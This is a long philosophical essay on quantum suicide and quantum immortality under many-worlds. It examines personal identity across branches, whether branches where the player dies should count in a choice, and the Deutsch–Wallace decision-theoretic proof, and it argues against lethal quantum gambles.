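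In the notation used for the three rules, the expectation for branch i is wᵢ under the objective question. Under the subjective question, it is wᵢ/S for each living branch, because the expectation is conditional on having a successor. Both answers use the Born rule, so O'Brien denies that immortalists have to alter it or add anything strange to physics.

The distinction between the two questions is the best defence of the premise that expectation concerns experience, because it allows that people can still be right to expect their own deaths in the ordinary sense. The defence works only if an agent can't find herself, in any sense, in a branch where she is dead, and that depends on what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one.

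### Personal identity when a person branches

When someone measures the spin of a silver atom, one later observer has seen up and another has seen down. She can't be strictly identical to both, because identity is transitive and the two would then be identical to each other, yet they now lead separate lives. The philosopher Simon Saunders listed the possibilities in 1998: she continues as neither observer, as both, or as just one.

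Derek Parfit's view fits the answer "neither", though it makes the question look unimportant. He held that there are no facts about personal identity beyond the physical and psychological ones. Once we know that both observers continue her memories and character, there is nothing more to learn about which of them is really her. He thought psychological continuity was what matters, and both observers have it equally. Theodore Sider's view gives the answer "both". On his account, "I" refers to a momentary stage of a person, and "I will see up" is true if that stage is suitably related to a later stage that sees up. The relation isn't transitive, since it connects the earlier stage with each observer but doesn't connect the observers with each other.

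In quantum suicide, these two views have the same consequence. One branch contains a person with the right connection to the experimenter, and the other contains nobody. No hidden fact could make the death branch the one where the experimenter ends up, so he can only expect to find himself in the branch with the survivor. O'Brien aims this point at mortalists such as Carroll, who cites Parfit with approval and denies that any one future self is the real one.

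On David Lewis's theory of identity, the experimenter is just one of the people involved in the branching. Lewis took a person to be a whole career extended through time and made up of many stages. When someone branches, there were two careers from the start, and they parted at the measurement. Before quantum suicide, then, there are already two people, one who is about to die and one who will live on. If the experimenter can't tell which of them he is, he can reasonably fear that he is the one about to die, and use the branch weights to decide how much to fear it. Lewis's theory of identity is therefore the one that best supports the mortalist, although Lewis himself took the immortalist view that one should expect only survival.

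O'Brien objects that this view requires a haecceity, an essence that makes someone the particular person she is, over and above all her observable qualities. Many supporters of many-worlds would reject haecceities because they want to add as little as possible to the quantum state. The objection seems too strong against David Lewis's own version, in which the two careers differ in an ordinary way, since one contains later stages that the other lacks. The harder problem is whether the experimenter has anything to be uncertain about while the careers still coincide. Saunders and Wallace have argued that the experimenter does, but Peter Lewis has argued against this. Wallace tentatively concludes that there may be no fact about which account of persons is correct.

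*Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) also treats David Lewis's fear of endless decline as a problem of telling persons apart across branches. It combines his theory with Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory, on which a later person is you only if nobody else continues you as closely. Nozick's condition doesn't obviously help a mortalist, because quantum suicide leaves only one survivor, whereas an ordinary measurement may leave two observers who continue you equally closely.

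A mortalist can also argue for uncertainty after the branching, which doesn't require two persons beforehand. Sebens (2015), in *Killer Collapse*, finds the certainty of survival somewhat plausible if death is immediate, but rejects it if there is any delay. During the delay there are several living copies, and each can ask whether she is the one who will live. Since only one will survive, he sees no reason why rationality should require all of them to be as optimistic as possible. He adds that they needn't live long enough to have the thought, because the survivor can work out later what she ought to have believed. In Szegedy's sixteen-player game, the players are asleep when the device produces its result, so there may well be a delay before the losers die. O'Brien replies that there is often no definite fact about when branching occurred, and he limits his own argument to cases without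 a delay. This limit leaves his argument intact but makes it much less useful to anyone tempted by a practical version of the gamble.

### Which question should guide a choice

Suppose there is no delay and a Parfitian view of persons is correct. Then the player will find herself only in the future where she is rich. She still has to decide whether this fact or the weights of all the branches should guide her choice.

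O'Brien holds that nothing objective settles this, so he thinks mortalists who call it irrational to ignore the death branches are committed to objective facts about what agents must value, which supporters of an austere many-worlds theory should be reluctant to accept. He also thinks the theorem of Deutsch and Wallace can't help mortalists, because it doesn't determine whether oblivion is among the outcomes that a self-regarding agent has to value.

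A mortalist doesn't have to claim that much, though. She can say that she cares about the branches where she dies, just as she cared about dying before she heard of many-worlds, and that nobody has given her a reason to stop. Carroll's concern for the successors who die is an attitude of this kind, and it requires no objective facts about value. An immortalist does need such facts if he says that everyone ought to let the subjective question guide self-regarding choices. O'Brien doesn't go that far and describes the disagreement as arguably a matter of subjective preference, whereas Peter Lewis claims that many minds implies that you should get into the box.

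O'Brien offers a reason to prefer the immortalist attitude. He imagines a society that depends on a particular source of energy. After more than twenty years, physicists discover that they should expect the technology to destroy everyone instantly within the next five minutes. The inhabitants eventually conclude that many-worlds is true and that they have been surviving in an ever smaller share of the weight. Those who believe they should expect to die are terrified at first, but nobody can stay terrified for decades while life goes on as normal. Many lose their fear or change their minds, and a new generation grows up expecting to survive. O'Brien takes this to show that the immortalist attitude is easier to live with, which he thinks can legitimately break the tie.

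His psychological prediction is believable, but it is poor support for the attitude. He writes that immortalism prevails in the story for economic, social and psychological reasons, not because its argument is better. The story also follows only the branches where the machines happen to have done no harm. Almost all of the weight is in branches where everyone is dead, and the dispute is about whether those branches matter. The survivors' peace of mind can't settle that, because the people who might disagree are dead.

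### Later changes of mind

Peter Lewis returned to the argument in *Quantum Ontology* (2016) and concluded that many-worlds, so far as it is viable, doesn't entail that you should expect to live forever. He now blamed the mistake on the assumption that a person must end up on some particular branch, as if we could get probabilities by counting branches or the people on them. Probabilities calculated that way conflict with the Born rule, so experiments rule them out. This undermines the idea that you must end up on some branch and, because you can't end up on one where you die, will end up on one where you live. It doesn't refute O'Brien, who uses weights to compare the branches where you survive.

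In *Our Mathematical Universe* (2014), Tegmark explains why he changed his mind and concluded that the experimenter should expect only the normal probability of survival. He argues that a person is less likely to find herself in a situation where she has less weight, and the survivor has much less weight than the experimenter had beforehand. After ten rounds very little weight is left, so an observer is far more likely to find herself at the start of the experiment than at the end.

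An immortalist can object that this compares the survivor with people at an earlier time, whereas the experimenter wanted to know what would come next. All his later successors are survivors, however small the weight of their branches. The objection is sound if he is asking only where he will find himself, but it gives him no reason to ignore the lost branch weight when he chooses. Tegmark's change of mind also weakens a smaller point in O'Brien's paper, which cites him as a prominent believer in many-worlds who considers the immortalist attitude rational.

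## Caring about the people in the branches one leaves out

Even if an immortalist is right that a player will find herself only in branches where she survives, the branches where she dies still exist. They contain her death, as well as her friends, her family and everyone else who was alive before the measurement. She can care about all of this without expecting to experience it.

### Preferences about what one will never experience

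The survivors-only rule is most tempting to someone who thinks that people can only care about their own experiences. Peter de Blanc (2009) argues against this view in *The Domain of Your Utility Function*. He calls a utility function perception-determined if it depends only on the signals an agent's mind receives from the world. Pleasure minus pain is perception-determined, but the number of living humans is not, since it can change without the agent noticing.

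De Blanc rejects the argument that, because the outside world affects an agent's decisions only through the state of her mind, she can choose only between experiences she anticipates. If she says she would die to save others, a defender replies that she must expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life. De Blanc doubts that anyone can feel that much in a few moments, but his main objection is that the defender confuses the agent's present mind with her future mind. When she deliberates, her present mind contains models of several possible futures. Each model includes much more than her own later thoughts, such as how many people are alive and how many of them have ice cream cones. She can base her utilities on any of it, and her preferences will still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

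A commenter under the post objects that an agent must reconstruct the state of the world from her perceptions before she can evaluate it. That is true, but her reconstruction can include events that she will never perceive. Another commenter offers a test in which your best friend is deathly ill and you can choose one of two pills. One heals him but leaves you convinced for life that he died. The other lets him die but leaves you convinced that he recovered, with occasional hallucinations of pleasant conversations with him. Someone who cares only about experience should choose the second pill, but presumably few people would.

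Papineau's secret garden is the same kind of example, set after the agent's death. If people can have preferences like these, a branch in which the player dies still has a utility for the player. But de Blanc shows only that the axioms allow such preferences, and they also allow an agent to care about nothing but pleasure minus pain.

### The bereaved

The people who would mourn the player are the most obvious reason for her to care about the death branches. Mallah, who has argued with many believers in online discussions, says that concern for those left behind is the main reason people don't attempt quantum suicide. He ranks it above fear of a failed attempt, doubts about many-worlds and doubts about the argument itself. This is his impression, not a survey result, but it fits the tone of the discussions. Under *quantum russian roulette*, a commenter jokes that the forum won't have any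 volunteers because its members are "all kinda friends and would miss each other".

In the sixteen-player game, a player who follows the survivors-only rule counts only the branch where they survive, and the other fifteen players are dead in that branch. A player who cares about them at all must therefore treat their deaths and fifteen bereaved families as certain. Another commenter imagines a whole society joining such games. Each survivor wakes up rich, but in a world with a sixteenth of its former population, where so few people are left to produce anything that the winners may be poorer in real terms.

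If only one person plays, the mourners are all in the branches that the rule excludes. O'Brien's immortalist can still count them, since he ignores the death branches only when he assesses utility from personal experience. The bereavement objection is therefore compatible with quantum immortality, and it gives nearly anyone sufficient reason not to play. But it can't be the whole objection, because it is based only on what a person's death would do to other people, not on what it would do to her.

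### A lottery that leaves no mourners

A variant that circulated on LessWrong tests whether grief was the real objection. A single player lets a quantum device choose her lottery numbers and goes to sleep. If the ticket loses, another device instantly destroys all life on Earth. In every branch where anyone is alive, she has won and her friends and family are there to share the money, so nobody in any branch is left to mourn.

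If grief were the only problem, a lottery that kills everyone unless the ticket wins would be better than one that kills only the player, because no one would be left to grieve. Hardly anyone would agree that it is better. If the ticket wins in one millionth of the branch weight, the lottery kills billions of people in the rest. People who find this monstrous must object to the deaths themselves.

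A defender of quantum gambling can answer that the new lottery is worse because it kills people who never agreed to play. Consent does matter, but it isn't clear what those people have lost on the defender's view, since each of them has a successor in the winning branch, just as the player does. If having a successor makes the player's death in other branches harmless to her, it should make the other people's deaths harmless to them too. Mallah worries that some believers will accept this conclusion, and warns that one might kill a very poor man in the belief that the man would end up somewhere better.

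O'Brien's immortalist could instead still value other people's lives in every branch. He would then refuse the lottery, and his preferences would be consistent. But he would have to say that a stranger's death in a losing branch is a serious loss, while his own death in the same branch is no loss at all. O'Brien also expects the mortalists in his story about the dangerous energy source to be terrified at first, though they can't be worrying about mourners, since the accident would leave none.

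### The person who dies

Carroll argues that the player's own death is bad for her in a way that her survival in other branches can't make up for. In an excerpt from *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019), published by Literary Hub as *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act*, he first asks whether, in a single world, you would mind being killed instantly and without warning, leaving aside how others would feel. Most people would, even though they wouldn't be there afterwards to be upset. He explains that the prospect upsets us now because so much of our present life depends on the future we expect to have. On many-worlds, a person can likewise want a long and happy life for all her future versions.

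Carroll adds that people on different branches are as distinct as identical twins, who also developed from a single origin. Suppose you are about to measure an electron's spin, with equal weights for up and down. A philanthropist offers you a million dollars if the result is up, provided you pay one dollar if it is down. Carroll thinks you should accept. But suppose the philanthropist arrives just after you have seen "down", announces that your other self is getting a million dollars, and demands a dollar from you. You have no reason to be pleased, because you and the person with the million are now different people.

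One successor's gain can still justify another's loss. Carroll recommends the bet in advance, although it is certain to leave one successor a dollar poorer. But he rules out telling the loser that she has already received her reward in another branch. The bet has to be worth taking with her loss counted in full, and the sixteen-player game fails that test by a wide margin. O'Brien describes a related example by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, in which a student wants to study both physics and history full-time and lets a quantum coin decide. One successor studies physics and the other studies history, but neither studies both, so it seems odd to say that the student got what she wanted.

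The philanthropist's story is less helpful when the loser dies at once, because nobody is left in that branch to go without compensation. Mallah tries to answer this problem by comparing slow and instant death. If the losers take several minutes to die, some copies of the experimenter are unharmed during that time while others are dying, and Mallah thinks the experiment was obviously a bad idea. Once the losers are dead, the survivors have gained nothing, because consciousness can't jump into them from the dead. If the deaths are instant, the survivors are physically identical to those in the slow case, so the outcome is no better. Mallah concludes that the outcome is bad because the total amount of consciousness has fallen.

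An immortalist can reply that slow deaths are worse because they involve suffering and fear, which instant death avoids. But suppose the losers spend their last few minutes awake, comfortable and unaware of the result. They feel no fear, yet each is about to lose a future she has plans for. An immortalist who accepts that this is bad has to say that taking away those pleasant minutes would turn a serious loss into no loss at all, which is hard to believe.

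### What the deaths add

Another argument concerns only what anyone gains from the deaths, not who suffers the loss. Suppose someone plays a lottery that she wins in branches with 1/16 of the total weight. In the harmless version she survives either way, and in the lethal version she dies if she loses.

1. The device makes the same measurement in both versions, so the winning branch has the same weight.
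2. Once the branches have separated, nothing that happens to the loser can affect the winner, who has the same prize, health and memories in both versions.
3. The winning branch is therefore equally good in both versions.
4. The versions differ only in the losing branches, where the player is alive without the prize in one version and dead in the other.
5. The lethal version is therefore better only if it is better to be dead than to have lost.

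People who lose an ordinary bet usually survive, whereas someone who loses at quantum suicide dies in that branch. *Quantum suicide what worlds count* relies on this comparison in its two lotteries.

*MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience* attributes the apparent benefit of the deaths to an intuition about who one will be. We picture the future as a tree of later selves and assume that a single thread of experience runs through it, so that exactly one self at each point is "really me". The others seem like zombies, whose lives we won't experience. If all but one of the later selves die, our experience seems bound to continue in the survivor, so killing the losers looks like a way of steering oneself towards the prize. The post considers this a mistake, because nothing in physics picks out such a thread for the deaths to steer.

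Mallah makes a similar reply to the philosopher Paul Tappenden, who argued in 2004 that a person's expectations can differ from the branch weights when her life is in danger. Mallah thinks Tappenden assumes that a person's total consciousness stays constant, so that the survivors' share rises when the others die. Events in one branch have no physical influence on another, so there is no reason to think this happens. This is a good objection to anyone who assumes the total is constant, but O'Brien doesn't. He can agree that the winner gains nothing from the deaths and still say that only the winner's life is relevant to his conditional question.

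A commenter under *quantum russian roulette* argues that there is no reason to play, because you can only break even or lose. If the theory behind the game is correct, playing only redistributes utility among your future selves, in a way most people would consider unjust, and if the theory is wrong, the result is much worse.

A defender of the lethal version can't easily dispute the physics in the comparison argument, but he can reject an assumption about value in its last step. That step assumes that each branch contributes separately to the value of the whole, so that equally good winning branches contribute equally whatever happens in the others. An agent who cares about the average over its successors denies this. The winner's life is no better in the lethal version, but it makes up the whole average there, compared with only a sixteenth of it in the non-lethal version.

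### Adding up lives or averaging them

The sum and the average can disagree only about choices that affect the risk of death, so everyday caution is some evidence of which one people care about. Someone who cared about the average over her surviving branches would have a selfish reason to avoid injury but none to avoid instant death. People who take care to avoid fatal accidents evidently don't think this way. An immortalist can reply that they formed these habits while believing in a single world, but he then has to explain why believing in many worlds should change what they want.

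Mallah writes the sum out in full:

U = Σᵢ Σₚ mᵢₚ qᵢₚ

Here i is a branch and p is a person. The term mᵢₚ is the amount of that person's consciousness in the branch, which shrinks with the branch's weight, and qᵢₚ is how good the chooser considers each unit of it. When the player dies in a branch, her own term becomes zero while everyone else's terms remain. The formula therefore counts both the lost life and the mourners' misery, and in the lottery that leaves no mourners, it counts everyone's lost life.

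Mallah admits that no utility function is correct or incorrect. To find out what someone wants, he suggests asking whether they would rather extend their life by reliving exactly the same moments or die. A person who chooses to relive them wants more consciousness even if it contains nothing new. Mallah says every supporter of the gamble he has discussed this with did want more, and had confused the amount of consciousness with probability. His evidence is his own conversations with people he was trying to convince. The question is also limited, because someone can prefer a repeated life to death without thinking that twice as much consciousness is twice as good.

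Adding up well-being across branches has absurd results if we count every branch equally. *Ethics in Many Worlds* considers a toy model in which every branch regularly splits into several copies. Suppose each one splits in two every day, and you can have five hours at a spa today or two hours in ten days. By then there will be 1,024 copies of you, so waiting gives 2,048 hours of pleasure in total, and you should apparently wait. Carroll imagines a machine that measures electrons over and over, doubling the number of worlds each time. If the universe is good on the whole, whoever switched the machine on would be the most moral person who ever lived.

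Both problems disappear if we multiply the value of each branch by its weight, because splitting leaves the total weight unchanged. Carroll points out that energy is conserved on many-worlds only if we weight it in the same way. *Ethics in Many Worlds* expresses some doubt about this, because a life in a branch of tiny weight feels no fainter than any other, and if experiences matter because of how they feel, it is unclear why their weight should make a difference. A commenter replies that weight generalizes counting how many people have an experience, and isn't a property of the experience itself. Two people in pain are worse than one, although neither feels any extra pain. This seems right to the extent that weight can replace counting, and it explains why a survivor who feels as alive as ever can't conclude that nothing has been lost.

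The best case for taking averages seriously comes from the researcher Carl Shulman, in a LessWrong discussion. People are used to predicting "my next experience". They remember those predictions working well, and many of their preferences are about what they predict. If many-worlds shows that there is no single next experience, it isn't obvious how to translate those preferences. Most people wouldn't accept a much lower standard of living in return for having many copies of themselves, all equally badly off. They don't start out wanting the largest possible sum over their copies, so anyone who recommends adding up needs to explain why they should.

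Another participant asked why we should translate the old preferences at all, when we could drop them and treat our future selves with the same empathy we extend to other people. The reply was that this would change ordinary decisions too, since someone that impartial about everything might have to give most of her money to charity. Shulman's point is a fair warning against assuming that everyone already adds up lives, but it doesn't show that averaging is the right translation. His copying example also differs from the lottery in an important way, because a person can refuse to pay to create extra copies and still object to killing successors who would otherwise have lived.

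### A billion copies

The computer engineer Wei Dai has tried to show that the sum isn't as obviously right as it looks. His post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* concerns copies of a mind that don't influence each other but stay identical because they run the same deterministic program on the same inputs. In a later discussion, he imagined a powerful being who tells you that you live in a deterministic simulation and offers you two options. Under option A, the being turns the simulation into your personal heaven. Under option B, it does the same and also creates a billion copies of the unmodified simulation, in which you live an ordinary life and die. The question is whether it would be crazy to choose A.

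Suppose A contains only heaven, worth 1,000, and B contains the same heaven plus a billion decent, ordinary lives worth 10 each. The sum is 1,000 under A and a little over ten billion under B, but the average falls from 1,000 under A to about 10 under B. Many people feel no strong preference for B, despite the billion extra decent lives.

Wei Dai then changes the story. After you choose A, the being reveals that it made the billion copies a few minutes ago, is appearing in all of them, and will instantly shut them off if you stick with A. He asks whether you still want A. He thinks the two cases are essentially the same and that both resemble quantum suicide. One person who accepted the equivalence said that death is bad only because of the life that could otherwise have followed, so failing to create a good life is as bad as ending one. Someone else pointed out that this seems to require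 us to increase the population until life is barely better than nothing.

A simpler response is to deny that the cases are the same. In the original story, choosing A kills nobody. In the changed story, which the quantum lottery resembles, you can't tell which simulation you are in, and nearly all the people making the choice are about to lose the rest of their lives. The comparison argument applies to them directly, since heaven is there whether or not the being shuts off the other simulations. Someone who sees a moral difference between ending a life and not starting one can therefore choose A at first and refuse it after the revelation.

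The forum user Roko found a similar clash of intuitions when his poll *What value extra copies* asked how much people valued copies of themselves that they could never interact with. Most placed little value on them. One respondent placed no value on copies that never diverge because "We are one person". Another saw no extra value in copies that stayed in lockstep, but would have loved to have copies who took up different careers and shared a mansion.

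In *MWI, copies and probability*, Roko tests this attitude on a respondent called Sly, who had said he placed no value on copies that didn't interact with him. Someone uses a quantum device on Sly without asking. In half of the weight it kills him instantly, and in the other half it gives him 100 dollars. The Sly who survives has 100 dollars, and has lost only a copy that he will never meet. Should he accuse the other person of attempted murder or say thank you? Roko concludes that many-worlds gives us a strong reason to care about our copies after all. Wei Dai sums up the problem as three intuitions, at least one of which has to go:

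1. We value extra copies of ourselves in other quantum branches.
2. We don't value extra copies that are merely somewhere else in space.
3. We ought to value both kinds of copies in the same way.

Dropping the first leads to the attitude behind quantum immortality, and Roko seems to drop the second. Dropping the third makes our values look arbitrary, but Wei Dai suggests this may not be a serious problem if human values are complicated anyway.

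A commenter objects that Sly would be just as angry if the device used ordinary randomness in a single world, where no copy dies. Another adds that if physicists discovered that the quantum state collapses, people would still care about much the same things. Both objections weaken Roko's claim that we value copies as such, but they don't support the gambler's case, because they suggest that the ordinary wish not to die is enough to make Sly refuse the device, however he feels about copies.

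The discussion also distinguishes two attitudes that the word "copy" conflates. Before the device operates, Sly can care about both of his possible successors, even if neither cares about the other after the split. He can therefore keep his answer to the poll, which was about copies with separate lives, and still object to anyone ending half of his own future. Whether he can consistently stop caring about the dead successor once he has survived is a separate question. Some commenters accepted the deal in principle. One did so only on a long list of conditions, including certainty about many-worlds, a perfectly reliable device and no effect on anyone else, and added that such conditions are never met in real life.

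*The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* examines a more radical view, that the number of physical copies of an experience isn't well defined and so can't matter. The losers would still matter on this view, because a winner and a loser soon have different experiences, and the loser's life is then not a duplicate of the winner's. If she dies in every losing branch, no surviving branch contains the life she would have led after losing.

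### An agent that does not care

None of this proves that an agent that cares only about the average quality of its own future experiences is making a mistake. If the agent also doesn't care about other people, it will accept the lottery that also kills everyone who would mourn it as readily as one that kills only the agent.

Such an agent can't, however, defend its choice by saying that the deaths help the winners, or that many-worlds leaves nobody to lose anything. It has to say that it would rather have no successor in a branch than one whose life is good but below average. Most people attracted to quantum gambling probably don't want that, so the comparison with the harmless lottery should be enough to dissuade them. The comparison won't dissuade an agent that does want it, but other people still have good reason to stop that agent, because they would die in the branches it ignores.

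## Whether consistency requires counting the death branches

An agent that cares only about the average quality of its own future will ignore the people who mourn it or die with it, but it could still be making a mistake by its own standards. Decision theorists usually judge whether a person's preferences are consistent, not what the person wants. Deutsch and Wallace tried to show that consistency alone requires a believer in many-worlds to weight outcomes by their branch weights. If their theorem covers death, counting only the branches where one survives is irrational even for someone completely selfish.

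### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

Deutsch published the first version of the proof in 1999. He wanted to prove that someone who knows every outcome will occur must still bet as if the weights were probabilities. Wallace has rebuilt the proof several times since, and *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace 2009) presents it with full mathematical rigour.

The agent in the proof chooses between acts. An act covers everything that happens in a quantum bet, from preparing the system to paying out, and it leaves the agent with some reward in each branch. Some of the assumptions concern what the agent can do. It can create branches with any weights it likes, receive any reward in any branch, and erase the record of a measurement while keeping the reward. The other assumptions concern rational preference, and these matter most:

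- Ordering: the agent can rank all the acts, and its preferences don't run in a circle.
- Diachronic consistency: if the agent's later selves would all prefer one way of continuing to another, the agent prefers it now. The same holds if some of them prefer it and the rest are indifferent.
- Branching indifference: the agent doesn't care about a branching that leaves its rewards unchanged.
- State supervenience: the agent's preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
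- Continuity: if the agent prefers one act to another, a small enough change to either act doesn't reverse the preference.

Wallace defends branching indifference on physical grounds. Agents branch at least trillions of times per second and any exact count is arbitrary, so nobody could act on a preference about the number of branches. He defends diachronic consistency by arguing that actions take time, so an agent in constant conflict with its later selves could never carry out a plan.

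The proof starts with two bets on a silver atom that has equal amplitudes for spin up and spin down. Bet A pays a prize on up, and bet B pays the same prize on down. After either bet, the agent can erase the record of the spin, so that only the prize or its absence remains. Erasing the record changes no reward, so the agent's later selves don't mind whether it happens, and by diachronic consistency the agent doesn't mind now. Once the records are gone, both bets leave the same physical state, so the agent must be indifferent between them.

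Unequal weights require one more step. Suppose bet C pays the prize in a branch of weight 2/3, while bet D has three branches of weight 1/3 and pays the prize in two of them. The agent can split C's winning branch in half without changing any reward. C then has the same weights and prizes as D, so the two bets are equally good. Arguments of this kind show that only the total weight of each reward matters. Wallace then proves a "dominance lemma": if two acts lead only to a better and a worse reward, the agent must prefer the act that gives the better one more weight. The final result is the all-branches rule, which is that some utility function exists such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher weighted sum of utilities.

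The same assumptions rule out weighting all branches equally. Suppose an agent gets a reward worth r if a spin is measured as up, and nothing if it is measured as down. With equal weights, the bet is worth r/2. If the winner then makes another measurement with two outcomes, two of the three branches contain the reward, and the bet is worth 2r/3. So before the first measurement, the agent would want the winner to make the second one, even though the winner would have no reason to care about it.

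### Life and death as rewards

The theorem leaves the agent's tastes open. Wallace (2002), in *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited*, says that decision theory constrains the structure of preferences but comes nowhere near determining them. It rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, but allows a taste that most people would find insane.

Life and death can be the two rewards in the dominance lemma. An agent that prefers life to death must then prefer whichever act gives life more weight. An agent that follows the survivors-only rule is indifferent between two acts that offer survivors the same prize, even if one carries a higher risk of death, so it must violate one of the lemma's assumptions.

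Some of Wallace's assumptions, however, fit death badly. He lets the agent receive any reward in any branch, but nobody can reward a dead agent or bring it back to life. He also calls an event "null" if the agent doesn't care what happens to its future selves, if any, in the branches where the event occurs. He remarks that an event is null exactly when there are no such selves, but his lemma proves that it is null exactly when its weight is zero. The two conditions agree in ordinary bets, but a death branch can have plenty of weight and no living successor. An immortalist might take the remark to justify ignoring that branch, but the lemma doesn't justify this.

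It seems possible to repair the proof by letting all the branching and erasing happen while the agent is alive, with death as the last event. The agent is then alive and has preferences wherever the argument needs them. But the repaired proof still includes death among the rewards, which is what immortalists dispute.

### Weight as a measure of care

Even someone who accepts the proof may wonder why weight should matter. In the dialogue that ends Wallace's 2002 paper, a sceptic's last question is why someone who cares about her successors because of how they are related to her should care about their relative weights. Wallace's spokesman replies that it would be irrational not to, relying on the view that a person about to branch should be uncertain which successor she will become.

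Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, contrasts this view with one on which there is nothing to be uncertain about. The person knows she will have several successors and must decide how much priority to give each one's interests. Wallace thinks both views are legitimate, but the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects the appeal to uncertainty. In *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), she argues that a principle of rationality alone gives a supporter of many-worlds everything she needs from probability. Greaves takes a branch's weight to measure how much the agent should care about what happens there.

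Greaves would rather give chocolate to a successor with more weight than to one with less, because "more of my future lies that way". She therefore has some sympathy for Vaidman's description of weight as a "measure of existence". She adds that a successor with little weight is just as real as any other, but that there is less of that successor.

This view doesn't support the survivors-only rule. Killing the losers of a quantum gamble doesn't create more of the winner, so a player who cares about successors in proportion to how much of each there is has no reason to divide by S. She adds up the weighted utilities and gets V(zero), or V(all) if she also cares about what happens in the branches where she is dead.

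A person can care about the branches where she dies. Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions*, points out that ordinary decision theory concerns only what the chooser cares about when she chooses. Price imagines creatures so short-lived that they never see the results of their decisions, and decision theory still works for them. Such creatures can choose according to how much they care about each future, but not according to uncertainty about which one they will experience.

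### A choice that looks different in advance

The survivors-only rule runs into trouble even if we never give death a utility. Consider an agent with three possible futures:

- X is a life with utility 1.
- Y is a life with utility 1.1 in 0.01 of the weight, and death in the other 0.99.
- Z is a life with utility 0.

If the agent has to choose between X and Y, it compares 1 with 1.1 and takes Y.

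Now go back to an earlier time, when a harmless measurement is about to divide the agent's future into two halves of equal weight. In one half it gets Z. In the other it will choose between X and Y. If it plans to choose X, it will be alive in every branch, so the plan is worth

1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5

If it plans to choose Y, it will be alive with utility 0 in half of the weight and with utility 1.1 in 1/2 × 0.01 = 0.005 of the weight. The living branches have a total weight of 0.505, and the plan is worth

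(0.5 × 0 + 0.005 × 1.1) / 0.505 ≈ 0.011

Beforehand, the agent much prefers to plan on X. But it knows that it will take Y when the time comes, even though all it will have learned by then is that it is in the half where it gets to choose. It would therefore benefit from committing to X in advance.

This agent violates the independence axiom, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four. If an agent prefers A to B, independence requires it to prefer a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions. Here the agent prefers Y to X, but prefers an even mixture of X and Z to an even mixture of Y and Z. In Wallace's terms, the agent violates diachronic consistency. Its later self in the Z half gets the same life under either plan, and its later self in the other half prefers Y, so the agent ought to prefer the plan with Y from the start.

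The reversal happens because S depends on the whole plan. Under the plan with Y, all the deaths fall in the half with the better lives, so 99 percent of the surviving weight is in the half with Z. Once the agent is in the half with the deaths, it no longer counts Z, and the deaths seem to do it no harm.

Wallace discusses a rule with the same fault, which the philosopher David Albert proposed as a joke. Albert's agent multiplies the weight of each branch by its own body mass there, on the grounds that there is more of the agent where it is fatter. Before branching, the agent wants its lucky later selves to gain weight and its unlucky ones to lose it, but none of those later selves cares about dieting. Wallace suggests that the agent would hire minders to make sure they followed its wishes. Albert's rule becomes the survivors-only rule if we assign a living agent a mass of one and a dead agent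 a mass of zero.

The conflict can also run the other way, which is more sinister. Suppose Z is an excellent life with utility 10, and Y offers a life with utility of only 0.9 where the agent survives. In the half where it has a choice, the agent would now take X. Beforehand, however, it values planning on X at 5.5 and planning on Y at about 9.9, so it would pay for a mechanism that kills its later self in nearly all of that half, against the later self's wishes.

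### What the conflict costs

Plenty of people violate independence in ordinary gambles, as the economist Maurice Allais argued in 1953, and they get by. We therefore need to ask what harm the violation does. In the original example, suppose the agent can use a lock that forces it to take X but makes its life worse by 0.1 in every surviving branch. With the lock, its plan is worth 0.4, which is far better than 0.011, so it uses the lock. It ends up with lives worth 0.9 and −0.1. It could have had lives worth 1 and 0 by taking X without the lock, so the lock leaves all its successors worse off.

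Someone can then offer to remove the lock for another 0.05. The later self accepts, because after both payments Y gives a life worth 0.95, while X gives 0.9. The agent has paid twice for the choice it would have made anyway. If it foresees this, it won't buy a lock that its later self can remove, but then it is left with the plan it values at only 0.011.

Wallace accepts that isolated conflicts of this kind happen, as when someone asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine. But Wallace thinks rational action would be impossible if such conflicts were everywhere, and branching is everywhere. That objection seems too strong against the survivors-only rule, because the conflict shrinks with the risk of death. Suppose Y gives a slightly better life, worth 1 + δ, at a small risk of death ε. The later self takes Y for any gain, while the earlier self approves only if δ is more than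 about ε/2. With a one in a million risk of death, they disagree only about gains smaller than about half a millionth. The agent could manage daily life well enough, but it could not rely on its plans when the risk of death is large, as it is in quantum suicide.

An agent could avoid paying for locks by making one plan at the start and keeping to it. It would then take X in the original example, even though Y looks better when the time comes. But the agent would no longer be using the survivors-only rule to guide each new choice. Its willingness to accept almost certain death for a gain of 0.1 would also depend on how well its other successors were doing in branches it could no longer affect or hear from. If Z were worth 3, for example, the best plan would be to take Y, because deaths in the half with the poorer lives raise the average.

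### Whether the proof begins too late

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* points out that Wallace, in his 2012 book, doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against the immortalist. It suggests that this is because the people who developed the decision-theoretic argument were mostly thinking of ordinary measurements, where every branch contains a successor. O'Brien compares the theorem to a machine that turns a set of possible rewards into rational preferences. The theorem doesn't determine whether oblivion is one of those rewards, so he writes that the proof "begins too late" to settle the dispute. He thinks an extra axiom requiring everyone to value oblivion would be arbitrary, because the Born rule can be derived without it.

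O'Brien is right that the theorem can't make anyone regard death as bad. But the example with X, Y and Z still counts against the survivors-only rule, because the calculation there used only the utilities of lives and discarded the death branches, as an immortalist recommends. The agent violated a principle that Wallace already needs for ordinary measurements, so the principle isn't an extra axiom against immortalists.

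O'Brien also doubts that diachronic consistency has a clear meaning when most of an agent's successors are dead. In his story about the dangerous energy source, some mortalists become immortalists after years of survival. This change looks inconsistent, but it is unclear whose preferences should count, because nearly all of their successors have died and have none. The example avoids this problem because the deaths come last. The agent is alive when it makes its plan and still alive in both halves when it has to choose.

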